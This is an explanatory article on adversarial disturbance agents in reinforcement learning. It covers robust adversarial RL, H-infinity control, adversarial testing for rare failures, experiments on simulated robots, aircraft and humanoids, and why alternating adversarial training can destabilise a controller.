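# Adversarial disturbance agents in reinforcement learning

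## What is an adversarial disturbance agent, and why train one?

An adversarial disturbance agent is a program trained to make another learned program fail. It learns through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The adversarial agent is rewarded when the other program does badly. In robotics, it usually applies forces to a simulated robot while the robot carries out a task. In games, it plays as the opponent. Engineers train such agents to make controllers more robust, to find faults before a system goes into use, and to collect examples of failure, which become scarce once a system works well. Interpreting the failures is harder, because some show how the system will fail in use while others show only weaknesses that a strong optimiser can exploit.

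A two-legged robot that has learned to walk on carpet in a simulator without falling can still fall on ice. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) use the move from carpet to ice to motivate their method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments on simulated walking and running robots, policies from ordinary training lost much of their reward when the friction in the test differed from the friction in training. One remedy is to list everything that might differ, such as friction and body mass, and train on many combinations, but Pinto and colleagues argue that no such list can be complete. An adversary instead searches for disturbances that make the robot fall, and the robot trains against those.

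### States, policies and returns

The standard model of a task like walking is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (for a walker, the angles and speeds of its joints) and a set of actions (the torques its motors apply). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over one run, or episode, and the value of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state.

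*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a corridor of three cells, where each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and entering the last cell gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is always to step towards the last cell, and its value is about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the far one. Both values depend on the 0.8, which is part of the transition rule. Ice changes a robot's transition rule but leaves the robot, its motors and its reward the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good policy for the rule it trains on, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will work well under any other.

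### Adding a second player

Adding an adversary turns the model into a two-player zero-sum Markov game. At each step both players observe the state and act, the next state depends on both actions, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The *protagonist* is the policy that learns the task, and the *adversary* trains against it.

If one of the two policies stays fixed, the other player faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the fixed policy is part of the environment. The optimal policy in that process is the *best response* to the fixed policy. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore be used to train an adversary against a finished system. When both players learn at once, each player's environment keeps changing, and the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

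A cautious protagonist would judge each of its possible policies by the return it gets against a best response, and choose the policy for which that worst case is highest. This is the *minimax* solution. In symbols, the protagonist's policy μ maximises, and the adversary's policy ν minimises, the value V(μ, ν). In the zero-sum games that matter here the order makes no difference:

max over μ of min over ν of V(μ, ν) = min over ν of max over μ of V(μ, ν)

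The common number is the value of the game. A pair of policies that attains it is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short of this. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against a best response. In matching pennies, one player wins a point if two coins match and loses a point if they differ. The value of the game is 0, and optimal play is to choose heads or tails at random. If that player always shows heads, they lose a point every round to an opponent who always shows tails, so the policy's exploitability is 1.

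A policy can score well against one opponent and still be highly exploitable, because the score depends on how both players play. Garrido-Merchán works through a game with two states in which optimal play guarantees the first player 4.74. One policy for the first player earns 6.71 against a particular opponent, but only because that opponent plays badly. If the opponent switches to a best response, the same policy earns −1.26. Its exploitability is the gap between 4.74 and −1.26, which is 6.0.

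### An error in the model as an extra force

The idea of designing against an adversary is older than its use in machine learning. In H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering, the designer assumes the worst disturbance instead of an average one. A *disturbance* is any input to the system that the controller does not choose, such as a gust or a shove. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one version as keeping cost low under the most harmful disturbance of a limited total size. The limit is needed because no controller could keep cost low against an arbitrarily large disturbance.

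The same design also protects against errors in the model. On ice, for example, the ground pushes back on the foot less than the simulator predicts. An engineer can reproduce this without changing the simulator's friction setting by adding a force at the foot that cancels the extra push. The model error thus has the same effect on the robot's motion as an outside force. A controller that keeps the effect of every disturbance small will therefore tolerate model errors, up to a size that depends on how small it keeps those effects.

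Morimoto and Doya brought this idea into reinforcement learning in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published as a conference paper in 2000 and a journal article in 2005. They preferred an adversary to random noise because modelling errors produce strongly correlated disturbances, which the usual assumption of independent random noise may not describe. For example, if a pendulum is heavier than the model assumes, the same error recurs on every swing.

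In their system, an actor controls the pendulum, a disturber adds a disturbing input, and a critic estimates the value of each state. The actor adjusts its policy to raise the value, and the disturber adjusts its own to lower it. The reward includes an extra term that increases with the square of the disturbance, which discourages the disturber from pushing without limit. In a simplified balancing task, both learned policies came close to the exact solution given by H-infinity theory.

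In a harder test, Morimoto and Doya trained their robust controller and an ordinary one to swing a pendulum up from below and hold it upright. Both trained on a pendulum of 1 kilogram with a friction coefficient of 0.01, and were then tested at 3 kilograms and 0.3. Only the robust controller could still swing the pendulum up, though the ordinary one needed fewer swings under the training conditions. One simulated pendulum under one altered setting is weak evidence for a general method. Still, the disturber had only added an input, so practice against it carried over to changes in weight and friction that it had never made.

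Morimoto and Atkeson (2002) applied a minimax design to a simulated biped, which kept walking under unknown disturbances that made standard controllers fail. Pinto and colleagues later used deep neural networks for both players, trained them in alternation, and named the method robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL). More recently, *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) treats quadrotor drone control as the same kind of game between a user and an adversary.

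Preparing for the worst case can lead to a different choice than preparing for the average. Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two actions that may lead to an outcome worth 10. The first succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the second with a probability of exactly 0.7. The first action is better if we use the midpoint of its range, 0.75, but the second is better if we use the worst case, 0.6. More data on the average outcome would not settle which criterion to use, because the two measure different things. Whether the worst case deserves this much weight depends on whether anything like it will happen.

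### Why random testing is slow

A simpler way to find failures is to run the system many times under ordinary conditions, but this takes a very long time if the system is reliable. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N episodes is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 0.05, giving a 95% chance of at least one failure, when N is about 3/p. At one failure per 100,000 episodes, the tester needs about 300,000 episodes and will probably see only a few failures.

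Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, ran into this with a simulated humanoid whose task was to stand without falling. The typical agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. The researchers would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than they had used to train it, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they compared 50 versions by random testing, 36 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36 even though they were not equally safe.

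Their adversary needed about 33 episodes to find a fall. It used a predictor of failure trained on falls by earlier, clumsier versions of the same humanoid. The adversary drew a batch of starting poses, ran the humanoid from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell. The search took an expected 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. The method relies on early and late versions of an agent failing in related ways, which held well enough in this task and in a driving simulator.

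Road vehicles have the same problem on a larger scale. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that evaluating an autonomous vehicle's safety in natural traffic takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. They add that the rarity of accidents hampers learning as well as testing, because nearly all the data comes from uneventful driving and contains little information about accidents. Each improvement in safety makes the informative events even rarer.

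An adversary searches for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance, so its results don't measure how common failures are. Uesato and colleagues limited this problem by letting their adversary choose only among starting poses that ordinary episodes also use, so every fall it found could have happened without it. An adversary that can apply arbitrary forces may cause failures that would never happen in ordinary episodes.

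### What adversaries are for, and what form they take

RARL popularized using adversaries to harden a policy. The protagonist trains against an adversary, and the engineer then deploys only the protagonist.

An adversary can also test a fixed policy, which is then called the *victim*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks that are often all called testing: finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. A method that succeeds at the first may not succeed at the others. Pinto and colleagues tested their hardened policies by training new adversaries against them, and those policies held up better than ordinary ones. But the hardened policies had already trained against similar adversaries, so the test favoured them.

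The remaining use is to produce data. Engineers can feed the failures that an adversary finds back into the policy's training, or use them to train a *safety critic*, a learned function that estimates whether taking an action in a given state will lead to failure. Strange failures may do little harm when the aim is a tougher policy, but they matter more for a critic because it learns to recognize danger from the examples it gets.

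Adversaries also differ in how they affect the system. A disturbance adversary acts on the robot or its surroundings from outside, and it may have powers that nothing in the real world has, such as changing the floor's friction mid-step. A *disturbance budget* limits how large, frequent or abrupt its interventions may be. An opponent adversary is another player in a shared environment and can make only legal moves. An opponent trained to defeat a fixed victim under that restriction is an *adversarial policy*. Ding and colleagues trained such opponents in six two-player video games and found that agents trained with several established methods could be exploited. They point out that most work on game-playing agents had measured success against fixed programs or human players, and these opponents do not search for weaknesses in this way.

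The two forms overlap. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) count pedestrians and other vehicles as disturbances, along with wind. A test engineer would call a car that cuts in front of a self-driving vehicle a disturbance, while a game theorist would call it an opponent, but the mathematics is the same.

### Representative failures and exploitable quirks

Lee and colleagues note that in many domains a failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. Such a crash is a real failure, but finding it shows very little about the quality of the driving.

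Judging a failure requires some description of the *operating distribution*, meaning the disturbances and opponents that the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. A *representative failure* is likely to occur in use, or has a cause that also produces other failures in use. An *exploitable quirk* is a failure that only an optimised adversary triggers and that reveals little about ordinary use.

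Calling a failure "representative" can thus mean that it is likely to happen, or that its cause also produces more likely failures. Suppose an adversary makes a walking robot fall by rapidly shoving alternate feet, a pattern that no floor or passer-by would produce. That exact fall is too improbable to matter much. But if the shoves worked because the policy never shifts its weight when a foot slides, the same defect will make the robot fall on ice. If they instead drove the neural network into a motor command that it issues in no other situation, the fall is representative in neither sense.

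These claims need different evidence. A claim about frequency requires a probability model of the disturbances, built from data or expert judgement. A claim about a shared cause requires a diagnosis, and ideally a repair that also makes ordinary falls rarer. The answer can also depend on the setting. A weakness that only a trained opponent can find may never matter for a warehouse robot, but it is a likely way to lose for a program that plays against strangers for money, because some of them will search for weaknesses.

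## How are the protagonist and the adversary trained together?

In RARL, the protagonist and the adversary act at the same time in the same simulation but learn in turns, with one policy frozen while the other learns. Pinto and colleagues tried the procedure on five small simulated robots in 2017, and engineers have since applied it, or variants of it, to aircraft and to walking robots outside the laboratory.

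### One step of the game

One of the five robots is the hopper, a single leg with a torso that moves forward by jumping. Its state is a list of 11 numbers giving the angles and speeds of its joints. At each time step, both policies take the same state as input. The protagonist outputs torques for the three joints, and the adversary outputs a force on the foot. Neither policy's input includes the other's current action. The simulator applies the torques and the force together, then computes the next state and a reward r. The protagonist receives r and the adversary receives −r.

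Over an episode of T steps, the protagonist's expected total is

R¹(μ, ν) = E[ r(s₀, a¹₀, a²₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a¹_{T−1}, a²_{T−1}) ]

where μ and ν are the two policies, a¹ is the protagonist's action and a² is the adversary's. The adversary's total is R² = −R¹.

The adversary's reward has no term for falling. The adversary learns to knock the hopper over because a fallen hopper receives no further reward, but a force that only slows the hopper down also increases the adversary's reward. What counts as a failure in RARL therefore depends on how the engineer wrote the reward for the original task.

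### Learning in turns

Standard methods for finding the equilibrium of such a game solve a minimax problem at every iteration, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of available actions. Pinto and colleagues avoid this by improving each policy a little at a time against the current version of the other:

```
give the protagonist and the adversary random starting parameters
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:

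    repeat several times (adversary frozen):
        run a batch of episodes with both policies acting
        collect the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards
        update the protagonist to increase its return

    repeat several times (protagonist frozen):
        run a new batch of episodes with both policies acting
        collect the states, the adversary's actions and its rewards
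        update the adversary to increase its return

return both policies
```

The protagonist's update uses only the states and its own actions and rewards. The frozen adversary is part of the protagonist's environment, so either half of the round can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist can overfit to a fixed one. If the adversary always pushed a walker to the right, the walker could learn to always lean left, and would then fall when nothing pushed it. In RARL, the adversary would learn to push left during its next turn of training.

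The protagonist and the adversary take turns training. Each turn has a limited number of updates, so neither policy becomes a full best response to the other before they switch. Training can become unstable when one learns much faster than the other.

The engineer sets the adversary's maximum force in advance. If the maximum is zero, RARL reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If it is too high, the adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing the task, so the protagonist has nothing to learn from.

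### Where the adversary pushes

Pinto and colleagues chose the points of attack by hand for each robot, using what they knew about its weak spots. All the robots except the pendulum have to move forward.

| Task | Robot | What the protagonist controls | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | A pole balanced on a cart | One force on the cart | The centre of the pole |
| HalfCheetah | A flat two-legged runner | Six joints | The torso and both feet |
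| Swimmer | Three links in a thick fluid | Two joints | The centre of the body |
| Hopper | A single leg with a torso | Three joints | The foot |
| Walker2d | A flat two-legged walker | Six joints | Both feet |

On the two walking and hopping robots, the adversary applies forces only to the feet, where errors in modelling friction would also affect the motion. It therefore cannot simulate a person pushing the walker's torso.

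### The 2017 experiments

Both policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Pinto and colleagues trained them with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. Training ran for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the other tasks. An iteration of RARL includes extra episodes for the adversary's turn, so it takes more simulator time than a baseline iteration.

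Results in reinforcement learning can vary widely with the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the random choices made during training. On Walker2d, for instance, only a small fraction of ordinary training runs produced a stable walk. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained 50 policies per task with different seeds.

They first tested the policies with no disturbance at all. Averaged over the 50 seeds, RARL earned more than the baseline on every task except the pendulum, which was easy enough for both methods to do equally well. The best single policy from each method gives a more mixed picture:

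| Task | Best baseline policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

The best RARL policy was 7% ahead on HalfCheetah and 8% ahead on Walker2d, but about 1% behind on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's higher average on those last two tasks therefore came from fewer bad runs, not a better best run. The percentile curves also support this. Pinto and colleagues sorted the 50 policies by return and plotted the return at each percentile, and RARL's curve was clearly higher on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper.

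This result concerns a different kind of robustness from the one in the carpet-and-ice example. A method that rarely produces a bad policy is useful because the engineer doesn't have to train many policies and discard most of them, but the resulting policy may still fail on a slippery floor.

Two other tests examined changed conditions. In one, RARL's policies did better against newly trained adversaries, but they had already practised against an adversary. In the other, Pinto and colleagues changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground, which neither method had varied in training. RARL's policies did better across a range of masses on four tasks and across a range of friction values on the three tasks where friction matters. When both changed together, on HalfCheetah and Hopper, RARL's policies did better for most combinations. The mass and friction tests are better evidence for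 the method, because the adversary had only applied forces and so gave the policies no practice with these changes.

### What the adversary learned to do

Pinto and colleagues also looked at the forces the adversary applied to two of the robots. When the pendulum's cart was still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of the cart's motion. After such a push, the cart has to go even faster to get back under the pole, and it may run out of track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, since the protagonist could have steadied the pole by slowing the cart.

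On the hopper, the adversary pushed backwards against the motion while the foot was in the air and upwards once the foot touched the ground. A foot's grip depends on how hard it presses on the ground, so lifting it slightly makes it more likely to slip. The adversary could not change the friction setting, but its upward push had much the same effect as lowering the friction. This may explain part of the hopper's better performance when Pinto and colleagues changed the friction, though they did not test that explanation by, for example, removing the upward force and training again.

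### Does the adversary sample the worst percentile?

Pinto and colleagues justify RARL with a risk measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For returns, the CVaR at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, so α = 0.1 gives the average of the worst tenth. They argue that an adversary that minimises the protagonist's reward ends up sampling from this worst fraction, and that its maximum force serves the same purpose as α, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller α.

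CVaR does have an exact interpretation as a game against an adversary, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) sets out for returns. The adversary in that game applies no forces. It changes how likely each outcome is, and it may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

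Here Z is the return and ξ is the factor applied to each outcome. The second condition keeps the probabilities summing to 1.

Suppose a walker earns 100 in 90% of episodes, 40 in 8% and 0 in 2%. Its average return is 93.2. At α = 0.1, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely. It raises the chance of a 0 from 2% to 20% and the chance of a 40 from 8% to 80%, so the walker never earns 100. The expected return falls to 32, which is the average of the worst tenth of the original episodes.

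By contrast, a cap on force lets the adversary produce outcomes that had no chance of occurring before. If nothing pulls on the walker's feet in the ordinary simulation, an episode in which something does has probability zero, and the CVaR adversary cannot produce it by multiplying that probability by ten. However, the CVaR adversary can use some bad outcomes that RARL's adversary cannot. If one starting pose in fifty is awkward, the CVaR adversary can make it ten times as common, while an adversary that only pushes cannot change the starting pose.

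The two limits also behave differently over time. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) consider an adversary that alters the transition probabilities at each step of an episode. They prove that its worst case equals the CVaR if the product of the factors it applies along any trajectory never exceeds 1/α. They work with costs, so their adversary raises the total instead of lowering it. With a limit of 10 for the whole episode, an adversary that makes one slip five times as likely can make the rest of that trajectory at most twice as likely.

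RARL's cap applies to each step separately, so the adversary can push with full force throughout. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of slipping on each of ten steps. An adversary that can multiply that chance by ten at every step makes ten slips in a row ten billion times as likely. With a tenfold limit shared across all ten steps, it could make them only ten times as likely. Chow and colleagues call models that allow the worst case at every step very conservative.

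A more basic difficulty is that a percentile needs a distribution. Pinto and colleagues define their CVaR over possible versions of the simulator, but RARL assigns no probabilities to those versions. They contrast RARL with an earlier method, EPOpt, which varies quantities such as mass and friction and trains on the worst of the resulting episodes. An engineer using EPOpt can at least say which range of conditions the worst episodes came from.

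Raising the cap on the adversary's force gives it more options, so the protagonist's worst-case return can only fall or stay the same. But no formula converts a cap in newtons into a percentile of real conditions. A walker that stays upright against any push of up to 10 newtons may be very safe or not safe at all in the worst 1% of real conditions, depending on what those conditions are.

### Later tests of the original method

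The returns from 2017 are now mainly of historical interest. The learning algorithms have changed, and later comparisons have been less favourable to RARL.

*RRLS* (2024), a suite of benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, compares RARL with TD3, a newer algorithm trained without an adversary. The scores are averages over a grid of altered environments and ten training runs. RARL scored higher on Ant, a four-legged robot (4651 to 2600), and slightly higher on a task in which a humanoid stands up. It scored lower on three tasks that Pinto and colleagues had used: HalfCheetah (207 to 2351), Hopper (276 to 733) and Walker2d (2493 to 2965). Some of these scores varied widely between runs, and RARL's standard deviation on HalfCheetah was more than four times its average. Even so, HalfCheetah and Hopper were among the tasks on which the original experiments had shown the clearest gains.

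Lee and Lee (2026) compared RARL with several other methods in *Taming the Adversary*, a study of their own variant. They used DDPG, another standard algorithm, with 20 seeds and turns of 10 episodes. At test time they removed the adversary and either applied a constant sideways force or changed the masses. They measured cost, so lower numbers are better.

On the single pendulum, RARL and plain DDPG performed almost equally well. Their costs were 0.59 and 0.61 with no disturbance, and 28.48 and 28.76 under the largest force, which was more than twice what the adversary could apply in training. With the least favourable masses, RARL did slightly worse, with a cost of 21.85 compared with 19.40 for DDPG.

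The double pendulum, which has a second pole hinged to the top of the first, is harder to balance. RARL beat all the existing methods in the comparison under the two largest forces, though it still fell in more than half of the episodes. Under smaller forces, a policy trained against random pushes did better. When Lee and Lee made the lower pole lighter and the upper one heavier, RARL had a higher cost than any of the other five methods in the main comparison. So training against forces does not always help when masses change, even on a robot this simple.

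### A fixed-wing aircraft

Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, applied RARL to a more realistic system. Their simulated aircraft, a model Cessna with a 2.1-metre wingspan and a mass of 4.9 kilograms, must follow a figure-eight path. The simulation includes sensor noise, control delays, gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 metres per second.

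The adversary disturbs the aircraft by altering the six coefficients that determine how the air acts on it, three for forces and three for turning moments. Marquis and colleagues used flight data to limit how far each coefficient could move from its normal value and how much it could change in one time step. The second limit rules out disturbances that fluctuate faster than real errors in the coefficients would. The adversary receives as input how far the aircraft is off course and how far the coefficients have already been moved.

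The comparison policies trained with random changes to the same coefficients, within the same limits. With each method, Marquis and colleagues trained four policies for 100 iterations and four more for 500, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. They then tested each policy in 1,000 flights against an adversary that had trained against a separate, conventionally designed controller. None of the policies had encountered this adversary, which removes part of the advantage that RARL's policies had in the 2017 tests.

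| Training | Iterations | Average distance from path (m) | Largest distance from path, averaged over flights (m) | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 | 8.50 | 6.67 |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 | 8.81 | 5.16 |
| Adversary | 100 | 5.83 | 10.85 | 5.56 |
| Adversary | 500 | 4.21 | 6.46 | 5.01 |

After 100 iterations, adversarial training gave the worst tracking of the four settings. Marquis and colleagues think these policies had probably not converged, because they had to learn to fly while the adversary was learning to stop them. After 500 iterations, adversarial training gave the best results on all three measures. Longer training didn't improve tracking for policies trained on random changes, so training time alone doesn't explain the difference.

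Four policies per setting is a small sample, but the results for large errors are consistent. The largest error in a flight was smaller, on average, for each of the four adversarially trained policies than for any of the eight policies trained on random changes. The average errors overlap slightly, with the worst of the four at 4.45 metres and the best of the eight at 4.37. Adversarial training mainly helped in the bad flights. The largest error occasionally reached 25 metres in the other three settings but rarely passed 15 metres after 500 iterations against the adversary.

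Marquis and colleagues also trained a new policy against an adversary for 1,000 iterations and compared it with a conventional controller. Under adversarial disturbances, the policy strayed an average of 2.77 metres from the path and the controller 5.96 metres. Under random disturbances, the averages were 2.29 and 4.98 metres. This is a good result for learned control, but it does not show how much the adversary contributed, because the researchers did not also train a policy for 1,000 iterations on random disturbances.

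In an example flight, the adversary mostly held the coefficients at their limits, since nothing in its reward discouraged extreme values. It switched to a more oscillating pattern as the aircraft came out of its first turn, when the controllers may be more vulnerable. It is unknown whether real errors in the aerodynamic model ever behave like this, and flight tests were still to come.

### Results on real robots

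Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation against an adversary that could push with up to 100 newtons. They added a constraint that ties the permitted loss of performance to the strength of the push. Without this constraint, the trained policy failed immediately. They then froze their policy and three comparison policies and trained a new adversary against each. The comparison policies failed at the first attack, while theirs withstood many. On real robots, the policy coped with stairs, slippery surfaces, kicks and pulls on the legs, but these demonstrations had no success rates or comparison policy. They therefore show that the training can transfer to hardware, but not how much the adversary helped.

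*Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports success rates for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot, kept RARL's alternating turns but changed much of the rest. The protagonist could already walk before the adversary was introduced. The adversary interfered with the robot's sensor readings and motor commands instead of pushing it, and received a small penalty each time it did so. The game was no longer zero-sum because the adversary had its own reward for making the robot unstable.

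The comparison policy trained with random disturbances of the same kinds and the same maximum size. Each policy made 50 attempts on each type of real terrain. Adversarial training raised the success rate from 54% to 90% on slopes and from 47% to 84% on stairs, with smaller gains on gravel, sand and grass. In a separate test with a two-minute dance, the robot lost its balance after 65 seconds with the comparison policy but finished with the adversarially trained one.

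Zhang and colleagues had also compared the policies in simulation. Under random disturbances, the success rates were 94% for the comparison policy and 97% for the adversarially trained one. Under attack from a learned adversary, they were 0% and 96%. The gaps on real slopes and stairs fell between these two. The simulated tests covered a different mix of tasks from the real ones, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the random test did little to predict how often the comparison policy would fall on real stairs, and the adversarial test greatly understated how well it would perform.

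## Why can this training destabilise the protagonist?

Pinto and colleagues reported that RARL "improves training stability", by which they meant fewer bad training runs. Control engineers, however, call a system stable if its state settles back after a disturbance instead of growing without limit. Adversarial training can make a controller that is stable in this sense unstable, even on very simple systems. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, showed how this happens in a linear version of the game, where a few lines of arithmetic are enough to follow the failure.

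### A linear version of the game

In their model, the state x changes at each step according to

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + C·w_t

where u is the protagonist's control and w is the adversary's disturbance. The protagonist's cost for the step is

Q·x² + R_u·u² − R_w·w²

The protagonist tries to minimise the total cost over an infinite horizon, and the adversary tries to maximise it. The first two terms penalise the protagonist for letting the state drift from zero and for using control. The last term penalises the adversary for its effort, which lowers the protagonist's cost because the game is zero-sum. This penalty replaces RARL's cap on the adversary's force.

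In general x, u and w are vectors and the coefficients are matrices, but Zhang, Hu and Başar give an example in which they are all single numbers: A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736.

Under standard assumptions, this game has an equilibrium in which both policies are linear. Each player multiplies the state by a fixed number, so that u = −K·x and w = −L·x, and learning means adjusting K and L. In the example, the state then follows

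x_{t+1} = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)·x_t

The system is stable if the number in brackets lies between −1 and 1. With no control and no disturbance, the state is multiplied by 2.7 at every step. A protagonist with K = −4.6 subtracts 2.07 from this, leaving 0.63, so the state shrinks by 37% per step. Without a disturbance, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 keeps the system stable.

### The H-infinity norm

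Even if a system is stable without an adversary, we still need to know how much damage an adversary can do. Control engineers use the *H-infinity norm*, which measures how strongly a system amplifies a disturbance. In this game, we start the system at rest and divide the protagonist's penalty from the disturbance by the adversary's penalty for applying it. The square of the norm is the largest ratio that any disturbance can achieve.

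Suppose the protagonist uses K = −4.6 and the adversary applies a constant push of w = 1. The state settles at −0.15/0.37, or about −0.41. From then on, the protagonist pays 3.64 per step and the adversary pays 2.07. The ratio is 1.76, and its square root is 1.33. No other disturbance does better against this controller, so 1.33 is the norm. For other values of K, the same reasoning gives

norm = 0.15·√(1 + K²) / (1.44·(1 − |2.7 + 0.45K|))

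where 1.44 is the square root of R_w. If the norm is below 1, every disturbance costs the adversary more than it costs the protagonist, so the adversary can't profit from pushing ever harder. Zhang, Hu and Başar call such a controller robustly stabilising. The example has three controllers of interest:

| K | What multiplies the state each step, without an adversary | H-infinity norm | Highest cost an adversary can cause, starting from x = 1 |
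|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | No limit |
| −5.4957 (equilibrium) | 0.23 | 0.75 | 34.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | 54.1 |

The norm is below 1 for K between about −6.66 and −4.95, a much narrower range than is stable without an adversary. The controller with the smallest norm, K = −6, cancels the whole state in a single step, but it uses so much control that its worst-case cost is 37.0, compared with 34.0 at the equilibrium.

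### When the adversary has no best response

If training starts from K = −4.6 and L = 0, the system is stable and the starting point looks reasonable. In RARL, the adversary might then update L while the protagonist's K stays fixed. The total cost is 36.7 at L = 0, 103 at L = 2 and 513 at L = 2.4, and it grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, where the number multiplying the state reaches 1.

The adversary therefore has no best response, because a slightly larger L is always better. Zhang, Hu and Başar ran this update with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and L still grew into the unstable region. A smaller step only delays the failure. Once the system is unstable, the total cost is no longer meaningful, so neither policy can learn from it.

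### When the protagonist exploits a frozen adversary

Starting from a controller with a norm below 1 fixes this problem but leaves another. Zhang, Hu and Başar also started from K = −6.6. This controller over-corrects, turning a state of 1 into −0.27. The adversary's best response is L = −2.5606, which pushes the state further in the same direction, to −0.65. The total cost rises from 48.1 to 54.1, as it should at this stage of training.

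The adversary's policy then stays fixed while the protagonist trains. The adversary subtracts 0.38 times the state at every step, whatever the protagonist does. That push was harmful when the protagonist was over-correcting, but if the protagonist corrects less, the same push supplies part of the correction by moving the state back towards zero.

The protagonist also gets credit for the effort. The frozen adversary pays 13.6·x² at every step, while the protagonist pays (1 + K²)·x². Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

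cost = (K² − 12.6) / (1 − (2.316 + 0.45K)²)

| K | Total cost against the frozen adversary |
|---|---|
| −6.6 | 54.1 |
| −5 | 12.5 |
| −4 | 4.6 |
| −3.5 | −0.8 |
| −3 | −53.7 |

Once K rises above −3.55, the adversary's penalty at each step exceeds the protagonist's, so the protagonist gains from every step in which the state is not zero. It therefore does better if the state shrinks more slowly. The total cost falls without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the state stops shrinking. Any further increase in K makes the system unstable.

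The controller becomes dangerous well before that point. At K = −3, without the adversary, the protagonist multiplies the state by 1.35 at every step. The system is stable only because of the frozen adversary's actions, and the adversary will change its policy on its next turn. RARL's alternating turns are meant to prevent this kind of overfitting, but here a single long turn is enough to cause it.

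### The double-loop algorithm

Zhang, Hu and Başar's remedy is to work out the adversary's best response again after every small change to the protagonist:

```
start from a K whose H-infinity norm is below 1
repeat:
    set L to a value that is stable together with K (L = 0 will do)
    update L until it is the best response to K
    take one small step that lowers the cost of K against this L
```

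Both updates use the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient descent that corrects for how often the system visits each state. With a step size of 0.005, the first update in the example moves K from −6.6 to about −6.37. The adversary then recomputes its response, which is weaker because the protagonist over-corrects less. At K = −6 the adversary's best response is to do nothing, and beyond that it pushes the other way. An adversary frozen at L = −2.56 would keep pushing in the old direction, which is why the protagonist could exploit it.

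By the convergence theorem, if the first K has a norm below 1 and the steps are small enough, every later K also has a norm below 1 and the sequence converges to the equilibrium. The error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, where N is the number of protagonist updates, so ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many updates. Convergence is faster near the equilibrium. An earlier algorithm by Zhang, Yang and Başar, in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019), also converged, but it had to force its policies back into an allowed set during training.

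To find the suitable first K that the theorem needs, Zhang, Hu and Başar start from any controller that is stable without an adversary and lower its norm directly until it is below 1. At each step they calculate the norm for a slightly larger and smaller K, estimate the slope from the difference, and move K in the direction that reduces the norm. In the example, this moves K from −4.6 to just past −4.95. From there, even a simple scheme with one update per player per turn reached the equilibrium quickly. An engineer without a model of the system can estimate the norm from data, but Zhang, Hu and Başar did not prove that this search always succeeds.

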